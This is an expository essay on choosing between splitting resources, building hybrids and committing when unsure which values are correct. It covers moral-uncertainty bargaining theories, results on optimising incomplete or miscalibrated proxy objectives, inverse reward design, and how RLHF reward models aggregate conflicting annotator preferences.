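A shared ingredient reduces the resources needed to serve two hypotheses, but the agent must still devote some resources to each separately. Sometimes a single use of resources does well under both. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. Instead of dividing the resources, they could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and describes two views as "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when one view's favourite use of them is nearly worthless according to the other.

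Forethought discusses people who trade with each other, but the idea applies equally to one agent that is unsure which view is right. Let h be the hybrid good's score under each hypothesis when it receives the whole budget. The hybrid's expected utility is h whatever the credences are, so it beats committing to one hypothesis whenever h is higher than the credence in the more probable one. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a hybrid that scores 0.7 is better than committing. This still works with increasing returns, because the whole budget goes to one good. By contrast, the 60/40 split scored only 0.28 with squared values and the same credences.

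Not every pair of views allows this. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but favour different deities, and no single act can worship both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob's views are more similar, but each of them probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than they do from a deal with each other.

The two cases differ because one life can have both bliss and wisdom, whereas Annie and Bob disagree about a single feature of the world, the object of worship. To judge how well a compromise can do, an agent should therefore ask whether the hypotheses require the same feature to be different things, since how similar they sound is a poor guide. Even rival worshippers may share an ingredient, such as a building both congregations can use, and then the calculation with min(a, c) and min(b, c) applies to them.

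Forethought is doubtful about hybrids when both views value resources linearly on a cosmic scale, because the ideal use of resources may be very specific. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses probably achieve far more value per unit of resources than almost all others. If the best use under each hypothesis is ten times as good as anything else, a hybrid that is the best use under neither achieves at most a tenth of the best use's value under each, and an agent with equal credences should commit to one hypothesis. Minds that are both blissful and wise would presumably have to spend some capacity on each, and people who care only about bliss may regard the capacity spent on wisdom as wasted. The size of that loss depends on how minds work, which nobody knows for the kinds of minds Forethought is considering.

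### Halfway between two designs

When two hypotheses call for different settings of the same feature, the obvious compromise is to set it somewhere in between. The agent then averages two designs instead of dividing a budget between them. For example, on the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the ideal future might contain a vast number of people with modest lives. On a critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above a certain level, it might contain far fewer people with excellent lives. A planner could aim for a medium-sized population with middling lives.

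Let the score under each hypothesis follow a bell-shaped curve around its ideal. A design at distance x from the ideal scores exp(−x²/2s²), where s is the width of the peak, so a perfect match scores 1 and a design one width away scores 0.607. The two ideals are a distance d apart, and the hypotheses have equal credence.

| Distance between the ideals | Expected utility of the midpoint | Expected utility of building one ideal |
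|---|---|---|
| s | 0.882 | 0.803 |
| 2s | 0.607 | 0.568 |
| 3s | 0.325 | 0.506 |
| 4s | 0.135 | 0.500 |
| 6s | 0.011 | 0.500 |

The midpoint is the best design only if the distance d between the ideals is at most 2s, or two widths of the bell curve. A bell curve is concave within one width of its peak and convex further out. When the ideals are no more than two widths apart, the midpoint lies on the concave part of both curves, so moving towards one ideal loses more value under the other hypothesis than it gains under the first. When they are further apart, the midpoint lies on the convex part of both curves, and the agent does better by moving to either side.

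When the ideals are slightly more than two widths apart, the best design is still a real compromise, though a lopsided one. At three widths, it lies only about 0.04s from one ideal, so it makes only a token concession to the other. At six widths, the midpoint treats both hypotheses equally but has almost no value under either, with a score of 0.011 under each.

When a design has many features, complementarity can make compromise worse than building one ideal, even if compromise is better on each feature alone. Suppose the ideals differ by one width on each of several features, and a design's score is the product of its feature scores. On a single feature, the midpoint scores 0.882 and building one ideal scores 0.803. With five features, the midpoint scores 0.535, slightly less than the 0.541 from building one ideal. With ten, it scores 0.287 against 0.503. Negotiators who reasonably split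 the difference on each feature separately can therefore end up with a design worse than either side's original proposal.

A life that combines bliss with wisdom avoids this problem because it has a lot of both, whereas an average of pure bliss and pure wisdom would have half of each. An agent should look for designs that combine features before it considers designs that average them.

### A good that no hypothesis mentions

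All these comparisons assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct, but the hypotheses may all leave out the same thing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a model of a robot that works for a human. The world has L attributes, and the human's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once, and each attribute k has a minimum value b_k. The robot optimises a proxy utility function that includes only J < L of the attributes. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

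To prove this, suppose the robot had settled on a state in which some unmentioned attribute was above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one of the mentioned attributes. This would increase the proxy score, so the robot would not have finished.

Hedging between proxies does not help if they all omit the same attribute k. Their credence-weighted average also omits k, so the theorem applies to it as it does to any single proxy. If value is really min(a, b, k) and the agent's hypotheses include only a and b, every division of the budget between those hypotheses scores 0.

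Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that a state in which an attribute reaches its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". In one of their examples, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The system then ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. This loss of about 30 per cent is serious but not disastrous. If the four attributes were perfect complements, or if utility were their product, the same final state would be worth nothing.

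Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimisation can end in disaster without complementary goods. Their second theorem assumes, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation ends up below that level if the minimum value of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

One set of conditions that guarantees this is additive values with diminishing returns, where the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. This is a problem for anyone who relies on diminishing returns to make uncertainty safe. If a relevant good is missing from the list, diminishing returns lead the agent to keep moving resources away from it and into goods where they hardly make a difference.

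One remedy in the same paper is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. A suitable proxy then measures true utility exactly in all the states the robot can reach, so every gain on the proxy is a real gain. Another remedy is for the human to keep revising the proxy. When the two remedies are combined, the human names only the attributes where resources currently do the most and the least good, the robot trades those off against each other while holding all the others fixed, and the human then names a new set. If the human's utility has diminishing returns and the resource constraint is suitably shaped, this process leads to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is difficult to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

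Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that it is unclear whether scenarios like these are easy to avoid. Their model concerns any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one learned from data. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from an agent that is extremely good at pursuing a slightly wrong objective. To make the objective safe, its designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and even produces valuable results. If they are right, an agent with an incomplete list of hypotheses should worry more about how hard it optimizes than about how it divides its budget.

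### Every good on the list, in the wrong proportions

Neth has criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxies with missing attributes, when a proxy can also include every attribute that matters but combine them too simply. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function that, like the true value function, rises with every attribute humans care about, but may trade the attributes off at different rates.

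An agent that optimises such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, where it cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that nothing more is guaranteed. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for any level of human value below the best achievable, some tradeoff proxy leads to that level or lower exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad. For any frontier point, however poor by human standards, some function rises with every attribute and has its maximum there.

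They illustrate this with an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. At least one proxy for the tradeoff between the two is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up customer satisfaction entirely.

Whether this matters depends on how bad the frontier gets, and here complementarity does make things worse. Take two goods and a budget of 1. If true value is a + b, every point on the frontier scores 1 and no tradeoff proxy can do any harm. If true value is min(a, b), the frontier runs from 0.5 in the middle to 0 at the ends. (The theorem requires a function that rises with each good separately, which min(a, b) does not. Adding a tiny bonus for each good fixes this and hardly changes the scores.)

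With a straight budget line, a very small error in the proxy can reduce the true value to zero. The proxy a + 0.99b weights both goods almost equally, yet its maximum is at a = 1 and b = 0, where the true value is zero. If the frontier curves outwards, as with a² + b² ≤ 1, the same proxy leads to a nearly balanced state. The proxy would need a much larger error to lead to an end of that frontier.

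Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, and that estimating how likely training is to produce one would take assumptions their model doesn't contain. They also find that human value can fall to the lowest feasible level only if the set of possibilities is oddly shaped. It has to contain a state such that no other state is at least as good on every attribute, and none is at least as bad on every attribute. One corner of a suitably tilted rhombus is an example. Lesser harms don't require such a shape, and for complementary goods on a straight budget line, nearly every linear proxy causes them.

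### When the truth combines the hypotheses

A naive hedge can also do better than careful calculation. Suppose a good life needs freedom (a) and companionship (b) in equal measure, so that its value is min(a, b). An agent who has never thought of this gives 51 per cent credence to the hypothesis that only freedom matters and 49 per cent to the hypothesis that only companionship does.

The agent's expected utility is 0.51a + 0.49b, which is highest when the whole budget goes to freedom, but the true value of that allocation is 0. An even split lowers expected utility from 0.51 to 0.50 and gives a true value of 0.5, the most that any division can achieve. Hedging can rescue the agent here because the two hypotheses, though each is wrong, together include every good that is needed. They did not when the truth was min(a, b, k), so hedging was useless in that case.

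Someone drawn to splitting in a case that looks linear may suspect that both goods are necessary. They can include that suspicion as a third hypothesis with credence q, rescaling min(a, b) so that the best use of the budget scores 1 under every hypothesis. If they divide the remaining credence between freedom and companionship in the ratio 51 to 49, an even split has the highest expected utility as soon as q is above 1 per cent. At 60 to 40, q has to be above 9 per cent, and at 90 to 10, above 29 per cent. So when the two simple hypotheses are about equally credible, including even a modest suspicion that both goods are necessary can make an even split the choice that maximizes expected utility.

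But a missing hypothesis can also count against compromise. If the truth is max(a, b), so that only the more abundant good counts, an even split achieves half of what full commitment to either good would. This probably doesn't describe freedom and companionship, but it may describe two rival research programmes when the world needs only one to succeed on a large scale. An agent that hedges because its list of hypotheses might be incomplete is therefore betting that the missing truth is a combination of those hypotheses, and it needs some reason to think so.

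## Which decision rules choose a compromise that no hypothesis values?

A flood threatens 100 miners who are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer thinks the two shafts are equally likely. If she blocks the right shaft, everyone survives, but if she blocks the wrong one, everyone drowns. If she blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and ten miners die. Leaving both open saves 90 people for certain, while blocking either one saves 50 on average, so she should leave both open even though she knows that blocking one of them would save everyone.

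In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) apply this well-known case, called Miners, to moral uncertainty. Blocking neither shaft isn't the best option under either possibility, but it scores 90 out of 100 under both. A hybrid good that does fairly well under two views is a similar compromise, and an agent should often choose it. Other compromises look just as moderate but are worthless under every hypothesis.

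### Giraffes and canaries

Kaczmarek and colleagues begin with a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide her fortune in proportion to her credence in each theory. Their principle, Proportionality, makes this a general moral rule.

Applying the rule literally leads to disaster in a case called Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are in Shaft A and twenty canaries in Shaft B. The agent knows this, but is equally torn between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which counts all creatures with moral standing equally, and Shelly Kagan's view that canaries have a lower moral status than giraffes. A giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views. A canary's life is worth 1 on Singer's view and 1/4 on Kagan's.

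| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(According to the description of the case, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if the agent blocks neither shaft. That would make the scores 18 and 9, but the table and the paper's later calculations use 16 and 8.)

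If the agent divides her bricks between the shafts, the water washes bricks and debris into both and kills every animal. An agent who treats the bricks as a budget and gives each view half therefore picks the worst option on both views. This is worse than falling short of a threshold, because half the bricks do less good than none. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the literal rule doesn't account for how the recommendations of different theories combine into one outcome.

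### Donations that cancel out

A split can fail even if every donation does what the donor intended. In the Procreation case, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative that leads to two extra births, a contraception initiative that leads to two fewer, or the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. The bed nets have some value on both theories, but less than the fertility initiative on total utilitarianism and less than the contraception initiative on anti-natalism.

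Let f, c and m be the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these values:

- under total utilitarianism, 10f − 10c + 3m
- under anti-natalism, −10f + 10c + 3m

If Jane gives half her money to fertility and half to contraception, the donations cancel out and she scores 0 under both theories, the same as if she had wasted the money. If she spends it all on bed nets, she scores 3 under both. The split fails even though returns are constant and there is no threshold, because each theory's preferred donation does harm according to the other.

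Suppose each theory has a representative who controls half the money and knows what the other wants. If both fund bed nets, each scores 3. If one switches to its own initiative, its score rises to 6.5 and the other's falls to −3.5. If both switch, each scores 0. Even with this knowledge, each representative does better by switching whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off than if they had both funded bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this an Each-We Dilemma, a term from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The representatives need a binding agreement to escape it.

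### What expected utility guarantees

An agent that maximises expected utility never chooses an option that is worse under every hypothesis than some other available option. If every credence is positive, each term of the worse option's expected utility is smaller, so the sum is smaller too. This holds whatever common scale is used, because multiplying a hypothesis's scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged.

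The common scale affects which of the sensible options comes out best, but partly blocking both shafts comes last on every scale. With the table's figures, blocking Shaft B in Mining Safari has an expected utility of 12.5, slightly more than the 12 from blocking neither. (With scores of 18 and 9, blocking neither would be best, with 13.5.) If we instead assume that the two views agree about the value of a canary, Kagan's scores are four times as high, and blocking Shaft A is best, with 25 against 24 for blocking neither.

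In Procreation, expected utility at equal credences is 3m, so Jane should put everything into bed nets. That remains the best choice until her credence in one of the theories passes 65 per cent.

Even with this guarantee, the chosen option may not be valuable. If the malaria charity did not exist, every division of Jane's money would have an expected utility of 0 at equal credences, and she might as well keep the money. Still, no available option would be better under both theories.

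An agent can also avoid worthless splits by always following the theory it finds most probable, a rule called My Favourite Theory. But then it misses good compromises. Lloyd gives an example in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, with credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in two theories. The more probable theory's favourite option scores 10 under that theory and −10 under the other, while a compromise scores 9 under both. My Favourite Theory picks the favourite option, even though its expected utility is only 0.2 and the compromise's is 9.

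### Maximin and the Nash product

Some rules favour balance between the hypotheses. Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest. The Nash product, which John Nash introduced for bargaining between people, multiplies together the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If one side gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule strongly favours options that give something to everyone.

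Suppose that each hypothesis values its share of the resources at the square of that share, and that each gets nothing without an agreement. If one hypothesis gets x and the other gets 1 − x, maximin maximizes the smaller of x² and (1 − x)², and the Nash rule maximizes their product. Both rules choose the even split, which is worth 0.25 under each hypothesis, even though giving everything to one hypothesis has an expected utility of 0.5 at equal credences.

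| Value of a share x | Expected utility chooses | Maximin chooses | Nash product chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | Even split | Even split | Even split |
| x | Any division | Even split | Even split |
| x² | Commitment to either | Even split | Even split |
| 1 from x = 0.7 on, otherwise 0 | Commitment to either | All divisions tie | All divisions tie |

The table assumes equal credences. When credences differ, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the credence in that hypothesis. If value grows as xᵏ under both hypotheses, the agent then maximises

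x^(kp) · (1 − x)^(k(1 − p))

This is highest at x = p for every positive k, so the weighted Nash product selects the proportional split whether the values are concave, linear or convex. With squared values and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it selects the 60/40 split, which earlier scored 0.28, compared with 0.6 for commitment.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain this insensitivity. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm of xᵏ is k times the logarithm of x, so changing k rescales the whole average without moving its maximum. In effect, the rule adds diminishing returns to whatever returns the hypotheses already have.

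Under squared values, the even split guarantees each hypothesis a score of 0.25, and an agent that dreads getting nothing may accept the lower total. When each threshold is above half the budget, every division leaves at least one hypothesis with a score of 0, so the lowest score and the product of the scores are always 0. A rule that maximizes either one therefore ranks the even split, which scores 0 and 0, equal to committing to A, which scores 1 and 0.

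Leximin, one repair for maximin, compares the second-worst scores whenever the worst scores tie, so it prefers either commitment to the wasted split. The Nash rule needs a separate requirement that the choice be Pareto-optimal, because maximizing the product guarantees this only if some option gives every party a gain. These results assume that the agent cannot choose at random. If it can, and each party's value is the square of its share, both rules prefer a fair draw for the whole budget to an even split.

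### A marketplace of moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues know that a literal proportional split can go badly wrong, but they want to keep what they find attractive in it. Their proposal, Moral Marketplace Theory, develops the idea of "internal bargaining" that Plant (2022) explored in *Wheeling and dealing*.

The agent imagines an economy in which each moral theory has a representative that ranks outcomes as the theory does and owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. Each representative may spend its share as it likes or make contracts with the others. If they agree on nothing, each spends its share on what its theory recommends, which gives the proportional split. A contract has to make both sides better off than they would be under that split.

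When several contracts would do so, the theory selects the one with the highest Nash product, counting gains from the proportional split. For two theories, this means maximising

(value of the contract to 1 − value of the split to 1) × (value of the contract to 2 − value of the split to 2)

The rule tends to share the benefits of a deal evenly, because gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of only 12. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged, so the agent doesn't need to put the theories on a common scale.

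Jane's representatives for deworming and soup kitchens have nothing to trade, so she divides her fortune in proportion to her credences. In Procreation, the proportional split scores 0 under both theories, and the product of the gains is

(3m + 10(f − c)) × (3m − 10(f − c)) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The product is highest when all the money goes to bed nets. The representatives sign a contract to that effect, and each gains 3.

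The answer changes if Jane's credences are unequal. If she has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, the proportional split scores 2 under that theory and −2 under anti-natalism, so the utilitarian representative has a stronger position. The best contract then puts about 12 per cent of the money into fertility and 88 per cent into bed nets. At 90 per cent credence, it puts about 78 per cent into fertility and the rest into bed nets. In both cases, the money that would have cancelled out under the proportional split goes to something useful. An expected-utility agent with the same scores would give everything to bed nets at 60 per cent credence and everything to fertility at 90.

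So the marketplace handles opposing values well, but increasing returns less well. With squared values, any move away from the proportional split hurts at least one representative, so they make no deal and the agent keeps the split, however large the loss. The loss grows with the number of theories. If ten theories are equally credible, each gets a tenth of the budget and scores 0.01, so the split has an expected utility of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for committing to one theory.

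The representatives could do better if their contracts covered more than one decision. Lloyd's property rights theory, an earlier relative of the marketplace, explicitly allows such contracts. In one of his examples, an agent receives 100 units of a resource now and 100 later, and each theory gives most weight to one of the two occasions. Each representative scores 750 if they divide the resources each time, and 1,100 if they agree that one decides now and the other later. The same arrangement helps with squared values if each year's spending counts separately. Two even splits give each theory 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 over two years, while taking turns gives each 1. If only the total over both years counts, taking turns doesn't help, because each theory still ends up with half.

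Thresholds create a different difficulty. Suppose both theories need 0.7 of the budget and their representatives own 0.6 and 0.4. Neither can do anything useful alone. If the second gave its share to the first, the first would score 1 and the second would neither gain nor lose. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss this kind of indifference in the case of George, who could donate his savings or buy his dream car. Singer's theory demands the donation, and common-sense morality permits both. They conclude that it is appropriate for the common-sense representative either to spend its share on the car or to hand it over.

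That verdict about George is sensible, since the car is worth at least something to him. The same reasoning, applied to the thresholds, would permit a split that is worthless under both theories. Nash's axioms, which the marketplace adopts, require the outcome to be Pareto-optimal. Enforcing that requirement rules out the worthless split, but it also means revising the lenient verdict about George.

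Lloyd's theory handles this case better because it replaces the Nash product with a rule he calls Position Maximin. The rule considers only Pareto-optimal outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the proportional split. A representative's satisfaction with an outcome is the fraction of these outcomes that it likes no better than that one. The rule picks the outcome that makes the least satisfied representative as satisfied as possible. It excludes the wasted split, and the agent may commit to either theory. However, the agent may choose the less probable theory, because a share of 0.6 gives no more bargaining power than a share of 0.4 when both are useless alone.

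Lloyd prefers this rule because it needs only rankings, which are all that some moral theories supply. It also leads to compromises like the one in Procreation. In one example, an agent has 100 units to spend on three goods. Each theory values its favourite good at 10 per unit, the other theory's favourite at −10 and the third good at 9. The proportional split scores 0 under both theories, but the representatives agree to buy only the third good, which scores 900 under both.

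### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices offer only a few distinct options, with no resource to divide. For these choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues adapt their theory by giving each representative a lottery ticket. The ticket's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in the moral theory that the representative stands for, and the winner decides what to do. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what they will do if they win.

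In Mining Safari, a draw without contracts would block each shaft with a probability of one half, giving Singer's representative an average of 15 and Kagan's 7.5. If both promise to block neither shaft, they get 16 and 8. Both gain, so they sign the contract and the agent leaves the shafts open. Nobody proposes partly blocking both shafts, because the tickets give each representative a chance to decide how all the bricks are used, rather than control over half of them.

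Sometimes the representatives can't agree on anything. Suppose an agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent credence in a theory that forbids it. Under a lottery, she would push him with a probability of 10 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version of their theory, in which the agent takes the option with the greatest chance of winning, so she does not push him.

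Oddly, this second version can leave an agent worse off when it gains options, if values are convex. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in hypothesis A and 0.4 in hypothesis B, and has to give an indivisible budget to one of them. A is more likely to win, so it gets everything, and expected utility is 0.6. If the budget becomes divisible, the marketplace gives each hypothesis a share equal to its credence. If each share is worth its square, expected utility falls to 0.28.

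Lloyd's theory also uses a lottery for discrete options, and lets the representatives trade their chances of winning. If the resource comes in indivisible units, each unit gets its own draw. Lloyd points out that the result approaches the proportional split as the units become smaller, and he counts this as an advantage, but with squared values it lowers the average score under each hypothesis. If two hypotheses have equal credence and there are n units, that score is 0.25 + 0.25/n, which is 0.5 for one unit, 0.375 for two and 0.275 for ten. Both representatives would therefore prefer a single draw for the whole resource, and under Lloyd's rules they could agree to one by contract.

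The result also depends on which decisions the representatives bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can also give a million dollars to prevent extinction or to help the homeless. She splits her credence equally between two theories. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction, while a common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly favours not killing. Letting the two die and funding extinction prevention scores 9 under both theories, and killing the one and helping the homeless scores −9 under both.

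When the representatives bargain over both decisions at once, each gives way on the question it cares less about, and Jenny gets the 9. When they bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and both options remain permissible each time. Jenny may then end up with −9, although both theories rank another combination far above it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this dependence on framing as a serious problem for Nash bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. This solves the problem for Jenny, who can easily decide both questions at once, but it helps less in an organisation whose departments settle their questions one by one.

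### Is a compromise better than a good gamble?

Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer their theory to maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is expected utility applied to the strength of moral reasons. They doubt that all moral theories share a scale. For example, an absolutist theory may recognise only permissions and prohibitions, while some forms of utilitarianism recognise only better and worse outcomes. They also think people who are unsure about facts want the best gamble, whereas people unsure about morality want the best compromise between the theories they find credible.

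Maximising expected choiceworthiness also rarely recommends a proportional split. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in the theory that favours deworming, and on each theory the favoured charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d. The 60/40 split yields 308, and giving everything to deworming yields 340. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this against the rule, though they don't claim that any of their arguments is decisive. The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that Jane should split her money in the first place.

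Lloyd takes that doubt seriously. People often divide their savings evenly among whatever funds a provider offers, so an investor offered four bond funds and one share fund may put four fifths into bonds. That is a bias, and the wish to split between moral theories could be another. Lloyd replies that his intuition in favour of splitting between moral theories survives reflection much better than the one about funds. He adds that the risks differ, because someone who bets repeatedly on a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, while a false moral theory will be false in every later choice too.

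This last argument gives an agent some reason to give something up for a guarantee. How much it should give up depends on the shape of the values, and the examples that make Proportionality attractive use values with favourable shapes. In his main example, Lloyd stipulates that neither theory is "risk loving", meaning that a certain donation is never worse than a gamble with the same average. This condition excludes convex values. With squared values, both theories rank a coin toss for the whole budget above a certain half of it. An agent can learn this from each theory separately, without a common scale. It is hard to see why an even division counts as the best compromise between two theories that both rank the coin toss higher.

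Bargaining has the advantage, whatever the shape of the hypotheses' value functions, that higher stakes do not increase a hypothesis's share of the budget. An expected-utility agent with a tiny credence in a religion that promises to save souls from eternal damnation may have to give it everything, because the stakes are astronomically high. In the marketplace, that religion's representative gets only a tiny share. If the religion's work needs a minimum amount of money, though, that share is probably wasted.

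### Robots that plan for the worst case

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a form of maximin into a robot's planning. They treat a designer's reward function as only evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. Any reward or penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot should be unsure which one she intended.

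The robot samples a set of reward functions that fit the evidence and takes the route with the highest reward under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected maximising expected reward because it amounts to planning with the average reward function and ignores how uncertain the robot is. In simulated grid worlds, their robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward function literally. In another test, new terrain matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The robot went to a target that matched on both sensors, a compromise that does well under both hypotheses.

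Worst-case planning suits these tests because a safe route nearly always exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that may be good, such as a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still describes maximising the worst-case reward as one way to plan.

All the reward functions in the 2017 experiments are linear in the features of a route. Suppose instead that a robot divides its working time between two tasks, and that the reward is the square of the share spent on the right one. If the robot chooses the whole plan with the best worst case, it divides its time evenly and guarantees a reward of 0.25. If the reward is instead 0 unless the right task gets at least 60 per cent of the time, every plan has a worst case of 0, and this rule gives the robot no reason to prefer finishing one task to abandoning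 both halfway.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a more cautious version, which takes the worst case separately at each step. It was more reliable in their experiments, partly because a small sample of reward functions is more likely to include a low rating for each type of terrain than a single function that rates them all low. But it can fail even with linear rewards. For example, Armstrong's robot is unsure whether the left or the right square yields reward. Every turn is worth 0 in the worst case wherever the robot spends it, so standing still in the middle forever ties with every other plan. A robot that took the worst case over the whole plan would divide its time about equally between the two squares.

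The worst case also depends on where each reward function is set to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one of two actions is set to zero under every function, the robot picks that action unless the other is better under all of them. They got the best results by using typical behaviour in training as the reference point for each route. A robot with a different reference point might well make a different compromise.

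A designer could let the robot consider convex rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the robot be able to do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible reward functions, which needn't be linear. But a worst-case planner that knows the rewards are convex still divides its time evenly. The only difference is that it calculates a guarantee of 0.25 instead of 0.5. An expected-utility planner with the same knowledge would commit to one hypothesis.

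### Getting the shape wrong

An expected-utility agent can still choose a worthless compromise if it assigns the wrong utility functions to the hypotheses. Suppose it gives A and B credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and assumes that the value under each is the square root of its share of the budget. Maximizing expected utility under that assumption gives A about 69 per cent of the budget. If each hypothesis in fact needs 70 per cent, this division scores 0 under both. If the value is instead the square of the share, the division has an expected utility of 0.33, compared with 0.6 for giving A the whole budget.

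The opposite mistake loses less value here. An agent that assumes squared values commits to A and gets 0.6. If the values are really square roots, the best division would have given 0.72, so the agent loses about 0.12, compared with about 0.27 for mistaking convex values for concave ones.

An agent that is unsure of the shape of the value functions can treat each shape as a separate value hypothesis. Suppose A and B are equally credible, and it is equally likely that both have square-root values or that both have squared values. An even split then has an expected utility of 0.479, committing to one has 0.5, and a division of about 95 to 5 has 0.526. The small share raises expected utility a lot if returns diminish and reduces it little if they increase. The even split becomes the best choice only when the agent is at least 74 per cent confident that returns diminish.

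## Do AI systems trained on conflicting preferences make such compromises?

The miners' rescuer and the donor Jane could choose which rule to follow, but a developer who trains a chatbot on people's judgements may combine those people's values by a rule that nobody chose.

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If annotators differ about what makes an answer good, each standard of judgement acts as a value hypothesis, and the share of annotators who use it acts as the credence in that hypothesis.

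### From choices to a score

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks answer a over answer b depends only on the gap between the scores r(a) and r(b):

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 75 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

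Suppose a wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with b. Everyone might slightly prefer a and sometimes pick b by mistake, or three quarters of the annotators might always pick a while the rest strongly dislike it. The fitted gap is 1.1 in both cases, but in the second it reflects only the share of annotators who prefer a, not how much better a is by anyone's standard.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this vote as a Borda count. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average chance of winning against the other answers, which is their Borda count. In elections, the Borda count awards points by rank, so with four candidates a voter's first choice gets 3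 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. Both versions put the options in the same order.

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for an answer, added up over all its opponents, has to equal the number it really had. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have had more real ones. (In practice, developers may add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

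The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, that the model can give each answer any score, and that the hidden context settles every choice except a tie. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has a vast space of possible answers and the model changes as data come in. The theorem is best read as an ideal case, and later researchers have relaxed several of its conditions.

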